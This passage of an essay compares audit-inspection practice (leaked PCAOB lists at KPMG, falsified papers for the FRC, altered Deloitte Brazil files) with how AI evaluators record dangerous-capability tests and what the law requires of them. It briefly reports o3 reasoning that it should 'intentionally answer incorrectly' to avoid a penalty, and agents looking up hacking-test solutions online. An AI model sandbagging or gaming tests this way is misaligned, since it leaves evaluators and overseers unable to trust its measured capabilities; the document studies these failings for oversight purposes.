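A partner with such a model still couldn't be 96 per cent sure of an inspection. Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits, of which the PCAOB inspects 50. If the model's scores for inspected and uninspected audits follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 45 of the 50 would also flag about 107 uninspected audits. A flagged audit would have about a 30 per cent chance of inspection, and an unflagged one 0.6 per cent. The partner couldn't tell which flagged audits would be inspected, but could ignore the threat for the other 850 or so with little risk. The PCAOB selected few audits at random in those years,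 and its greater use of random selection since should have made inspections harder to predict.

A firm's internal inspections can be easier to predict. *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, an early version of Aobdia and Petacchi's research, found that partners could predict when their firm would review them and which audit it would choose. Teams put extra effort into that audit, but neither audit fees nor the quality of the client's reporting changed, which suggested that the teams were merely working less efficiently.

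In a later draft, reporting quality did improve, but only where the firm's internal inspection programme was effective. At other firms, the extra hours had probably gone into excessive documentation. The published results are more favourable. Reporting quality improved somewhat in the inspection year, and it also improved after a bad rating if the PCAOB had not judged the firm's programme deficient. The published result deserves the most weight, but a finding that changed this much between versions probably depends on how the researchers measured quality and grouped the firms.

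Aobdia and Petacchi also found that the extra effort made a good rating more likely. Suppose a team normally spends 1,000 hours on an audit but 1,100 when it expects a review. The reviewers grade a 1,100-hour audit, and the firm may take the result as evidence about its 1,000-hour audits. Predictable reviews therefore make the firm's ordinary work look better than it is, even if every grade is accurate for the file reviewed.

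### Why firms don't simply add hours

Extra hours would have solved the problem in the manufacturer example, but most partners in Houston and Stefaniak's survey had to work within client fees. Partners reported they couldn't raise those fees enough to recover the full cost of the work inspections had added. They also said new documentation and auditing requirements had added to their workload pressure. An early version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites research by Johnson and co-authors on clients' unwillingness to pay higher fees. Fees did rise after poor inspections in DeFond and Lennox's study, so clients pay for some of the extra work, but the rest has to come out of the firm's profits or other parts of the audit.

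Auditors also have strong reasons to put inspectors first. The partners in the 2013 survey said that inspection findings harmed their pay, promotion prospects and reputation, and one said inspections put teams "under tremendous pressure". An error that auditors miss may never come to light, whereas the PCAOB has to publish its inspection results. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, it is the only US regulator with inspection powers that must by law report publicly on every inspection of a public company auditor.

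For *PCAOB Inspections* (2019), Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter collected 55 surveys and 20 interviews from auditors of various ranks and firms between 2012 and 2017. The respondents saw inspectors as prosecution, judge and jury. If inspectors set the test, apply it and judge the auditor's response, auditors have good reason to learn what inspectors like to see in a file.

Auditors who agree to talk about inspections may have stronger feelings about them than other auditors, and people tend to complain about whoever grades them. Research described in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *How Do Auditors React to Being Inspected?* found that auditors generally want to learn from inspections, despite the stress. Both accounts can be true, because an auditor who takes a criticism seriously may still have to take hours from another client to act on it.

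### Clients that gained and clients that lost

Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024) looked for these shifts in real audits in *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime*. They used more than 20,000 annual observations of companies from 2010 to 2019, and estimated each audit's inspection risk with a statistical model of how the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect.

Auditors worked harder and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls where the risk of inspection was high. They were also slower to accept that a client had fixed an old weakness. These clients later restated their accounts less often, which is encouraging because inspections sometimes cause restatements, so more inspections should have led to more of them.

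One drawback was that auditors were more likely to resign from clients with high inspection risk. A resignation may protect investors if it warns them that something is wrong. But the company still needs an auditor, and may end up with a smaller firm that has less expertise and that the PCAOB inspects only every three years. Resignations might also explain part of the improvement in restatements, if auditors dropped the clients whose accounts were most likely to be wrong.

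The second drawback was that clients with relatively low inspection risk received less attention when auditors' resources were most stretched. In the University of Kansas' account of the research, *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model*, Wilkins says this happened in small offices, which have less freedom to move staff. When these offices spent more time on high-risk clients, audit quality was lower for the others. Bhaskar's students also neglected the safer client only when their effort was tightly limited. The laboratory and real offices showed the same pattern, which makes a shortage of staff or time a convincing explanation.

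The hardest part of such a study is separating inspection risk from misstatement risk, because the PCAOB picks audits whose accounts look likely to be wrong. A careful auditor would work harder on those clients even without inspections. Christensen and colleagues ran several tests and concluded that auditors responded to inspection risk beyond their response to misstatement risk. But their measure of inspection risk was rough. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* gives their selection model an AUC of 0.78, though it warns against comparing this directly with its own 0.961. Random error in a measure usually makes its effects look smaller, so the true response could be stronger than the study found. But if partners know of risks that the model leaves out, part of the apparent response to inspectors may be a response to those risks.

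If auditors neglect low-risk clients, that should also show up in the PCAOB's own results. In 2016 Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, said that less risky audits might have fewer deficiencies because they are simpler, or more because firms give them less attention. Later figures don't settle the question, because randomly selected audits did almost as badly as those selected for risk in 2023, which fits neglect, but much better in 2024.

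### Random or risk-based selection

In a 2013 panel discussion, Franzel asked, "what's happening on the audits that partners think are not being inspected?" Random selection is the obvious remedy, because an auditor can't safely neglect any client if inspectors might choose it. In its summary of the receivables experiment, the American Accounting Association suggests that regulators consider selecting more audits at random.

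The manufacturer example shows what random selection can do. Inspectors read one of the two accounts in 60 per cent of audits, and the auditor knows how they choose:

| How inspectors choose the account | Hours on stock | Hours on receivables | Errors missed per 100 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always receivables | 50 | 50 | 4.4 |
| Either account, with equal chances | 61 | 39 | 3.7 |
| Stock four times as often as receivables, matching the risk of error | 70 | 30 | 3.5 |

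Choosing accounts to inspect at random is much better than focusing on the wrong account, but slightly worse than choosing them in exact proportion to risk. Random selection therefore limits the harm when a regulator misjudges where the errors are. It helps less when the regulator judges risk well, provided it doesn't ignore low-risk areas altogether.

Selecting whole audits at random leaves fewer inspections for the risky ones. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 audits and 50 inspections, about 150 of the audits might look risky. If inspectors aim 40 inspections at those 150 and draw the other ten at random from all 1,000, a risky audit has about a 28 per cent chance of inspection and any other audit 1 per cent. If they draw all 50 at random, every audit has a 5 per cent chance. The deterrent for the risky audits falls by more than four-fifths, and these are the audits for which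 Christensen and colleagues found benefits.

Partners sign several opinions a year, so even a 1 per cent chance of selection per client adds up. A partner with ten low-risk clients would have about a 10 per cent chance each year that the random draw picks at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰). That is probably enough to matter to somebody whose pay and promotion depend on the inspection result.

The PCAOB announced in 2020 that it would select more audits at random. According to the University of Kansas, the random share was about 20 per cent until 2019 and nearly 40 per cent in 2021 and 2022. The PCAOB staff's figures for annually inspected firms are much lower, at 16 to 21 per cent from 2022 to 2024, so the increase may have been concentrated among smaller firms or may not have lasted. Wilkins questions why the PCAOB made the change without evidence that the old approach was failing, and thinks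 the benefits of risk-based selection outweigh its drawbacks. But the data in that study end in 2019, so they can't show whether the extra random inspections helped the neglected clients or weakened the deterrent for risky ones.

Bhaskar also objects that auditors who can't predict inspections may feel unable to manage the risk, become more anxious and make worse decisions about every client. Nobody has tested this, and it is a minor worry because the original experiment's evidence about anxiety was weak. A more practical concern is that auditors may respond by documenting everything more heavily, which would leave less time for other work on every client's audit.

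On the present evidence, it makes sense to choose most audits by risk, but enough at random that partners can't assume inspectors will skip their safer clients. The random selections would probably help most in small offices, where Christensen and colleagues found neglect. The case for randomness is stronger within an audit, because inspectors already have the file open. Reading one extra, randomly chosen area would add far less work than opening another audit, and the manufacturer's auditor could no longer assume that nobody would look at the stock.

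## Altered files and leaked inspection lists

Auditors are allowed to guess where inspectors will look, but some have obtained the inspectors' confidential plans or changed files before inspectors read them. Inspections are vulnerable to this because the auditors under review write and keep the records.

### KPMG's advance lists

The PCAOB's inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 US KPMG audits in their 2013 inspections, and the SEC's accounting staff were highly critical. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how senior partners in the office responsible for quality control responded.

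In May 2015 KPMG hired a member of the PCAOB team that inspected its audits. This person had copied confidential documents onto a personal hard drive before leaving the PCAOB. The documents included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the areas inspectors would focus on and the criteria for choosing audits. The recruit's superiors asked for the list and got it. The recruit also passed the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the 2016 inspections.

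No file seems to have changed because of the 2015 list, since KPMG had already locked all but two of the files against editing. The 2016 leak came earlier in the process, on 28 March, when a PCAOB inspector who was angry at missing a promotion telephoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its opinions on their accounts, but the audit teams were still within the 45 days then allowed for assembling the files. Staff from the quality control office went through the files of seven banks on the list and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to make. One partner hid the purpose by telling the teams that the review was routine follow-up on all 35 audits in a programme that monitored work on loan-loss allowances.

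The PCAOB had often criticised KPMG's work on these allowances, but this time it had no comments on the general allowance and described two of the bank audits as unusually good. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on loan losses in six of them. If six deficient audits had been distributed at random among the seven reworked audits and the ten replacements, the chance that all six would be replacements would have been less than 2 per cent.

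The comparison is imperfect because the clean result covered only the general allowance, and inspectors who knew about the scheme may have read the replacement files more critically. Still, the comparison suggests that auditors can greatly improve an inspection result by editing the file after signing the opinion.

In February 2017 the same inspector supplied a list of 47 audits, late in the audit season but while auditors were still working on them. A KPMG leader called it "information that's too good not to use". But a partner who was warned about an inspection suspected where the warning had come from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, and KPMG told the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant papers. In June 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating in internal training exams.

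### False papers for the FRC

KPMG staff in Britain invented documents during inspections. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) sets out an independent tribunal's findings about two of these inspections, which the law firm Osborne Clarke dates to 2015 and 2017.

The first case concerned the 2014 accounts of Regenersis. Two of the auditor's employees helped create a working paper on goodwill, which is broadly the premium a company has paid for businesses it bought. The paper falsely recorded that the audit team had done certain work, and the two employees misled inspectors about when it was written. The second case concerned the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a large construction and services company. Audit staff produced false minutes of meetings and a false spreadsheet on how the team had chosen construction contracts to test.

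Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham (2023), in *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG*, explain that the staff presented the new documents as papers from the original audit left out of the file by mistake. An honest firm gives the same explanation when it finds a genuine document late. Inspectors who accept a late document, such as the spreadsheet in the earlier bank example, therefore need to check that its date is real.

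The tribunal set KPMG's fine at £20 million, then reduced it to £14.4 million because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and admitted misconduct. The partner in charge of the Carillion audit was fined £250,000 and excluded for ten years from the main professional body for accountants in England and Wales. Three other former employees received smaller fines and exclusions of seven or eight years. The most junior employee involved, who had created false minutes on a manager's instructions, received a severe reprimand. The director who led the Regenersis audit had already settled, admitting recklessness about whether statements to inspectors were misleading, according to the FRC's *Settlement with KPMG LLP and Stuart Smith* (2022).

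The FRC opened its investigation in November 2018, after KPMG reported what it had found about the Carillion inspection. It added Regenersis in July 2019, after a second report from the firm. The tribunal concluded that the misconduct came to light only because KPMG reported it. But The Accountant reports that Stephen Haddrill, then the FRC's chief executive, told MPs that forensic checks would have uncovered the additions to the Carillion file. That is possible, since computer records can show when a document was created, but the FRC had missed the false Regenersis paper for about four years.

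### The Carillion file and the company's collapse

The Carillion audit allows a rare comparison of a file review with a known outcome. *KPMG defends role in Carillion audit* recounts that KPMG approved the 2016 accounts only months before the company revealed an £845 million hole in them. Carillion made that announcement on 10 July 2017 and went into liquidation the following January. The *Final Notice* (2026) from the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator, censured the company for breaking market abuse and listing rules between July 2016 and July 2017.

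The FRC began inspecting the 2016 audit only after the July announcement. In the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee and Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Haddrill said he thought it had last reviewed a Carillion audit in 2013. The grade is confidential, but in the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), he said that inspectors had been "seriously concerned" and agreed that the review was worse than most. The inspectors took the unusual step of referring the audit for possible enforcement. In a letter to MPs, the FRC (2018) said that its consideration of enforcement was well advanced when Carillion failed.

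The later investigation supported the inspectors' concerns. The FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* describes failings in numerous areas of the audits for 2014, 2015 and 2016. Three from the 2016 audit show their scale:

- KPMG tested selected contracts in detail but obtained very little evidence about the rest, which accounted for more than £1.4 billion of revenue.
- The team identified more than £600 million tied to "higher risk" and other "notable" contracts, yet accepted provisions of £50.1 million as reasonable.
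- It did minimal work on an arrangement under which banks paid Carillion's suppliers early. The invoices involved reached £472 million, and the accounts did not disclose that this was in effect another form of financing.

The inspectors had therefore recognised a bad audit within about six months, even though KPMG staff had given them false papers. One of those papers was about which contracts to test, an area where the investigation later found a large gap.

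This is still weak evidence that file reviews can predict a collapse. The FRC opened the file because Carillion had already announced huge losses, and knowing about them may have made the inspectors harsher. An inspection of the 2014 or 2015 audit would have been a better test. During that period, the FRC asked Carillion for about a dozen extra disclosures in its accounts, but it didn't look at the audit, because the disclosures did not affect the figures.

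The investigation also found that the file was already unreliable before any inspector asked for it. The team finished some procedures more than six weeks after the date of the audit report but recorded them as done before that date. The partner sometimes told the team to record a review of working papers without making sure the review had taken place.

### Deloitte Brazil's altered papers

The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu Auditores Independentes* (2016) concerns the Brazilian firm's audit of the 2010 accounts of Gol, an airline with securities listed in New York. Senior members of the audit team knew Gol lacked support for a potentially material amount of the maintenance deposits it reported as assets, but the firm approved the accounts.

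On 8 March 2012 the PCAOB told the firm that it would inspect the audit and named the areas it would examine. Fieldwork began 18 days later. The partner in charge used the notice to have the file altered, so inspectors received changed versions of 56 papers from the audit and 14 from Gol's quarterly reviews. Some changes hid the team's acceptance of Gol's plan to write off the deposits gradually. Others made it look as if the team had considered an accounting rule that it identified only months later. For another client's audit, a manager set a computer's clock back so that new CDs would appear to date from the time of the audit.

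The firm assured inspectors that nobody had changed either file after it closed. The PCAOB opened an inquiry into the Gol audit in October 2013. The firm handed over the altered papers and withheld the originals, and several partners later lied under oath.

The deception began to fail in October 2015, when PCAOB investigators confronted the partner with evidence that somebody had altered presentations to Gol's audit committee. Deloitte Brazil then compared its files with the originals and reported the 70 altered papers. In February 2016 the investigators pointed out that some of the other client's papers had modification dates well after the file should have closed. By then, a manager who had altered papers for the Gol inspection had come forward with secret recordings of colleagues. In one, a senior partner told the manager to move any evidence off the office computer.

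The firm admitted the alterations and paid $8 million, which the PCAOB's *Protecting Investors through Enforcement* describes as the Board's largest penalty up to then. With a few exceptions, the firm could not accept new clients for audits under PCAOB rules until it had improved its quality control. The PCAOB also sanctioned 12 individuals. In March 2017 it sanctioned the firm's former chairman and chief executive for failing to cooperate with the investigation (PCAOB, 2017).

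### Which safeguards worked

Routine inspection did not expose any of the three schemes. Rules against misleading inspectors did not prevent them, and the Brazilian firm's assurance that its files were unchanged was false. At KPMG in the US, the people running the scheme were responsible for quality control, so the firm's oversight offered little protection until a partner outside the group became suspicious.

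Locking the files worked better. KPMG's leaders had a leaked list in both 2015 and 2016, but they reworked files only in 2016, when most were still open. The firm has since started locking electronic files within two business days of issuing the audit report. The PCAOB's newer 14-day limit would also have helped, because on 28 March 2016 it would already have closed every file whose report came out before 14 March.

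Locking working papers cannot protect against a leak that arrives during the audit, as the 2017 list did, or correct a false record. The lock also has to be technically enforced, because a deadline alone did not stop Deloitte Brazil's staff from changing papers long after it had passed. The settlement required the firm to adopt systems that preserve working papers and control changes to them.

Copies held outside the auditor's control are a useful second safeguard. In 2015 Deloitte Brazil denied that a particular presentation existed, but PCAOB inspectors had kept the version they received three years earlier. That version had been altered, so it disproved the denial but didn't show the original wording. A copy taken when the file closed would also have shown the original wording.

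The most effective safeguard was reporting by people who knew something was wrong. The British tribunal cut KPMG's fine by £5.6 million, which gives other firms a reason to report themselves. In the Brazilian case, the PCAOB required the firm to let staff report misconduct anonymously and to ban retaliation against them. The tribunal thought the junior employee should have questioned the instruction to create minutes, but a junior who depends on a manager for promotion may need that protection to do so.

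### Why detected cases cannot show how common tampering is

Tampering continued into the 2020s. In February 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred Heber Maughan, who led every listed-company audit at the firm MaughanSullivan, and imposed a $10,000 fine, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes*. Maughan had given inspectors altered papers for five audits during inspections in 2020 and 2023. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* describes a 2026 case in which a Hong Kong firm's papers for one audit did not show who had done the work, who had reviewed it or when. The order did not accuse the firm of tampering, but missing names and dates would make later changes harder to spot.

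These cases cannot show how common tampering is, because nobody knows what share of it is detected. Dyck and colleagues could estimate the share of misreporting that is detected because Arthur Andersen's collapse led to fresh scrutiny of its former clients. Nobody appears to have re-examined a large set of audit files in a similar way.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard regulators look. Bloomberg Tax counts 37 PCAOB disciplinary actions of all kinds in 2025, down from 51 the year before. If tampering cases fell along with the total, that would not mean auditors had become more honest.

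The known cases are also probably not typical. If each person who knows about a scheme has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, a scheme known to 12 people has a 46 per cent chance of exposure, and one known to two people has about a 10 per cent chance. Large conspiracies at famous firms may therefore be overrepresented, while a partner who changes a few papers alone is less likely to be exposed.

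A regulator could directly measure tampering with audit files after they close. It could copy randomly chosen files on the day they close, without telling the firms which audits it will inspect, and compare the copies with the versions inspectors later receive. This would not reveal papers that were already false when the file closed, like some of those in the Carillion file.

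## What AI evaluators record and who may see it

AI evaluators keep files too, but nothing like AS 1215 specifies what they must contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, an evaluator might give a model 40 hacking tasks on a practice network and report that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. To check that conclusion, an outsider needs to know how the evaluator ran the test and what the model did.

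### What belongs in the file

An evaluation's result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do by using prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A model that fails when simply asked to break into a server may succeed with a code editor, a network scanner and ten tries. A reported failure therefore partly reflects how hard the evaluator tried.

The best evidence of what happened during a test is the transcript, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the transcript to also include the model's reasoning steps and the changing state of the test environment. One transcript of an agent, a model that takes actions through tools, can cover thousands of steps.

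A complete file for the hacking test would contain the following:

| Part of the file | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | A model that refuses to attack a server may still be able to |
| Access terms, including time and computing budget | A few days with a restricted model give weak evidence of what it can't do |
| Tasks | Some may be impossible because of a fault in the test |
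| Prompts and tools | The elicitation may have been half-hearted |
| Number of attempts, and the limit on each | Rare successes appear only with many tries |
| Transcripts | They show how the model succeeded or failed |
| Scoring rules, and who applied them | A marking error can turn a success into a failure |
| Excluded runs, with reasons | The evaluator may have discarded the successes |
| Exchanges with the developer | The developer may have asked for changes to the test or the report |
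| Reasoning from results to conclusion | The evaluator may have chosen the pass mark after seeing the score |

The number of attempts matters more than it might seem. Suppose the model tries one task 20 times and never succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, the highest *p* that would still produce 20 failures at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

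This gives a *p* of about 14 per cent. An attacker who tried ten times would then have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 failures instead of 20, the upper limit falls to 3 per cent.

Excluded runs can change the result just as much. Suppose the model solved the task in three of 60 runs, and the evaluator discarded those three because the model had found the solution on a website. The evaluator could truthfully report no successes in 57 runs. The exclusions might be right, but a reader who wasn't told about them couldn't judge whether they were.

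### What an outsider can reconstruct

Most published reports give only part of this file. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model, for example, includes a test of whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI rewrote the multiple-choice questions of a published test, ProtocolQA, as open-ended ones to make them "harder and more realistic". The change is sensible because it stops a model from guessing among four options, but it also means that readers can't compare o3's score directly with scores on the original test. An outsider would need the rewritten questions and the rules for marking free-text answers to repeat OpenAI's version.

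Far more of the file is public for the evaluation described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and published the transcripts of all 21,730 runs. Publication is easier because none of these tests was meant to measure dangerous capabilities. An outsider can look up what an agent did in a given run, read the answer it submitted and dispute the mark. The researchers also disclosed gaps. For example, they did not run one model on a web-browsing test because it would have cost about $20,000.

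Even so, an outsider can't be sure which model produced a given transcript. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the version of a model offered under the same name without notice, and that some resellers could be serving a compressed version. Only the company running the model can confirm what it served on a particular day. The transcripts also can't show whether different prompts or better tools would have raised the scores, though anyone can test this with the published software.

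Reports by specialist evaluators tend to leave out the conditions of the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how thoroughly they covered nine subjects, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for access and resources. It was 0.15 for what the paper calls integrity, meaning how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them.

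Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators: the non-profit METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes. All seven scored zero on integrity, and only three gave any information on access. These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, and practice may have improved since. But readers can't easily work out an evaluator's independence and access from the results, so reports should describe both.

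### Two formats for reporting

Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators add an "audit card" to their reports. It would cover who they are, what they tested and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any independent review. Evaluators would also have to state assumptions, justify choices and admit limitations. The format is useful mainly for disclosing the relationship between evaluator and developer, which technical reports tend to leave out.

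STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, covers the test itself in more detail. Its first version has 28 criteria and applies to tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Among other things, a report should give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. It should also state what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. Under another criterion, the report should say what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong and whether the evaluator registered those conditions beforehand. For the hacking test, the evaluator might commit in advance to calling the model dangerous if it completed any of the five hardest tasks, which would make such a success harder to explain away.

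Neither format would give an outsider the whole file. No STREAM criterion specifically covers excluded runs or the evaluator's correspondence with the developer, and one example question and answer is enough to meet the criterion on test items. STREAM doesn't set a period for keeping transcripts. It is a standard for published reports, as McCaslin and colleagues make clear, and a report can be well written even when the test it describes is poor.

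Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a model's correct answers about making a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations, including national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Such sharing is the closest existing practice to letting an inspector read an auditor's file. But the developer decides what to share, and the statement is worth less if the independent body read only a summary of the transcripts.

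### When transcripts changed the result

Transcripts are long and take a lot of work to read, but *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which scores alone were not enough. Some of these researchers work for organisations that make tools for reading transcripts, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the cases come from several evaluators and many are easy to check.

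In some cases the score was too high. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents taking hacking tests had looked up solutions on blogs. Looking up the answer to a known puzzle is poor evidence that a model could break into a system nobody has written about, even though a real attacker can search the web too.

Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all of one agent's results on an airline customer-service test because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. The agent had come with the test's official software. The scores alone had not revealed the problem, which the researchers found in the transcripts after they had paid for the runs.

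Scores that are too low matter more in tests for dangerous capabilities, because they make a model look safe. On three of the leaderboard's tests, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The obstacle may not have caused the failure, but an evaluator who sees only the score can't tell a model that lacks a skill from one whose browser crashed. One of these three tests also told agents not to guess, and some models withheld correct answers they had found. METR discovered a scoring error that had led it to underestimate one Claude model by 16 per cent.

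Kirgis and colleagues give the most detailed example, from the same airline test. Thirteen models attempted its 50 tasks and were scored on how reliably they could complete each task five times in a row. The average score was 20.8 per cent. The researchers had AI models read the transcripts and judge whether the official marks were right, then checked the tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On the other 25, the average score was 40.0 per cent.

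These figures imply that the models averaged about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks:

(50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) / 25 = 1.6

The researchers started by looking for tasks that almost every model failed, and removing such tasks is bound to raise the average, so the doubling is less surprising than it looks. Whether the tasks were really faulty matters more, and there is some independent evidence that they were, because another team had already found many of the same faults. If the 50 tasks had tested hacking skills, the original score would have made the models look half as capable as they were.

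Transcripts can also reveal risks that no score would. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score would bring a penalty and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. A model that never considered deception would get the same result in the second test, but a reader of the transcript would worry more about o3.

Reading transcripts is also prone to error. The leaderboard's researchers used an AI tool to search for shortcuts and other problems, then checked a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This check shows how often the tool raised false alarms, but not how many problems it missed. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing such tools against human judgements on transcripts not used to tune them, and refer readers to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) for a fuller procedure.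 They also want model developers to release transcripts routinely, with gated access for independent evaluators where secrecy or safety requires it.

### What the law requires of developers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. All three put their main duties on the developer, and the heaviest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

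| | Developer must publish or file | Developer must keep | Who else sees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part | Anything it blacks out of those documents, for five years | The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| **New York**, from January 2027 | The same | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives similar summaries and may add reporting rules |
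| **Illinois** | The same, plus a yearly audit report from 2028 | The same, plus the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and five years after | The auditor sees the materials it reasonably needs; the state's emergency agency and attorney general can ask for the audit report, with redactions |

The record-keeping duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only information that a developer removed from a published document, so it doesn't cover a transcript that never went into one. A developer could therefore publish a one-paragraph summary of the hacking test, delete the transcripts and still satisfy this rule. The bill also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would be hard to prove that a summary was false without the transcripts.

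New York's RAISE Act originally went further, requiring large developers to record and retain information on the specific tests they used and the results, according to JD Supra. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) no longer includes this requirement. It lets the state office consider further reporting requirements, so the office might restore part of what the amendments removed.

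The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

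The Commission also has stronger powers than the American state offices. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If the hacking test's model fell under these rules, the Commission could ask its provider about the test and seek access to examine the model directly. With access, it could repeat the test, a check that audit inspectors lack because they can't re-audit the company. But a new test would not show whether the first evaluator had done its work properly, and the provider may not have the evaluator's notes or discarded runs.

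### What the law requires of evaluators

The three state laws set almost no duties for evaluators. California's and New York's mention outside evaluators mainly as something the developer has to report on. The laws do not tell evaluators what to record or how long to keep it, and the penalties for breaking the reporting rules apply to large developers. These duties also don't apply to a government institute that tests models, because it is not a developer.

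Illinois comes closest to regulating an outside reviewer. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", describe the methods and the information reviewed, list the people involved and sign the report.

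But this auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own safety framework, rather than testing what a model can do. In the hacking example, the auditor might ask for the evaluator's report and any transcripts the developer holds, as materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The Act doesn't clearly oblige the evaluator to hand over anything it holds, and sets no penalty for an evaluator that refuses.

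The auditor may also have trouble keeping a proper file. To protect trade secrets and material that could help an attacker, the developer may understandably require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. But an auditor who can't copy the evidence can't show it to a later inspector, who would have to rely on the auditor's description or ask the developer for the same documents.

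The Act mentions auditors' "work papers" only to exempt them from public records requests if they reach the state. It doesn't require the auditor to write or keep any, and it gives the state no explicit right to demand them. State officials receive even the audit report with redactions. The state laws are far from a standard for evaluators' records, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees them as an emerging national standard for developers' transparency.

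None of these laws gives any public body a specific power to inspect an AI evaluator's own records. A court could presumably order an evaluator to produce documents in a lawsuit, but normally only after something had gone wrong and if the documents still existed. New York's office could ask developers to file more of what evaluators send them, but its new rules would have to fit a law that regulates developers.

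What an evaluator keeps and who else may read it currently depend mostly on the evaluator's own policy and its contract with the developer. Staufer and colleagues note that confidentiality agreements can hinder even a review by colleagues in the evaluator's own organisation. None of the three state laws prohibits an evaluator from deleting every transcript the day after publishing its report, though doing so might break its contract.

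## What an inspection of AI evaluators' records would require

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields from food safety to finance. Citing the PCAOB's experience, they recommended an audit oversight board for AI. The board would monitor auditors and decide what standards they must meet, and it could be independent or part of a public agency.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants outsiders to audit the leading AI models (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) called for a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.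 Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which such a body would presumably oversee.

Both groups envision auditors who do more than test models, and neither works out how an inspector would review an evaluator's file. Experience with audit inspection suggests eight requirements. Those marked "inference" are drawn from the evidence on auditors, and neither group proposes them for AI.

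| Requirement | Experience with auditors | Proposed for AI by |
|---|---|---|
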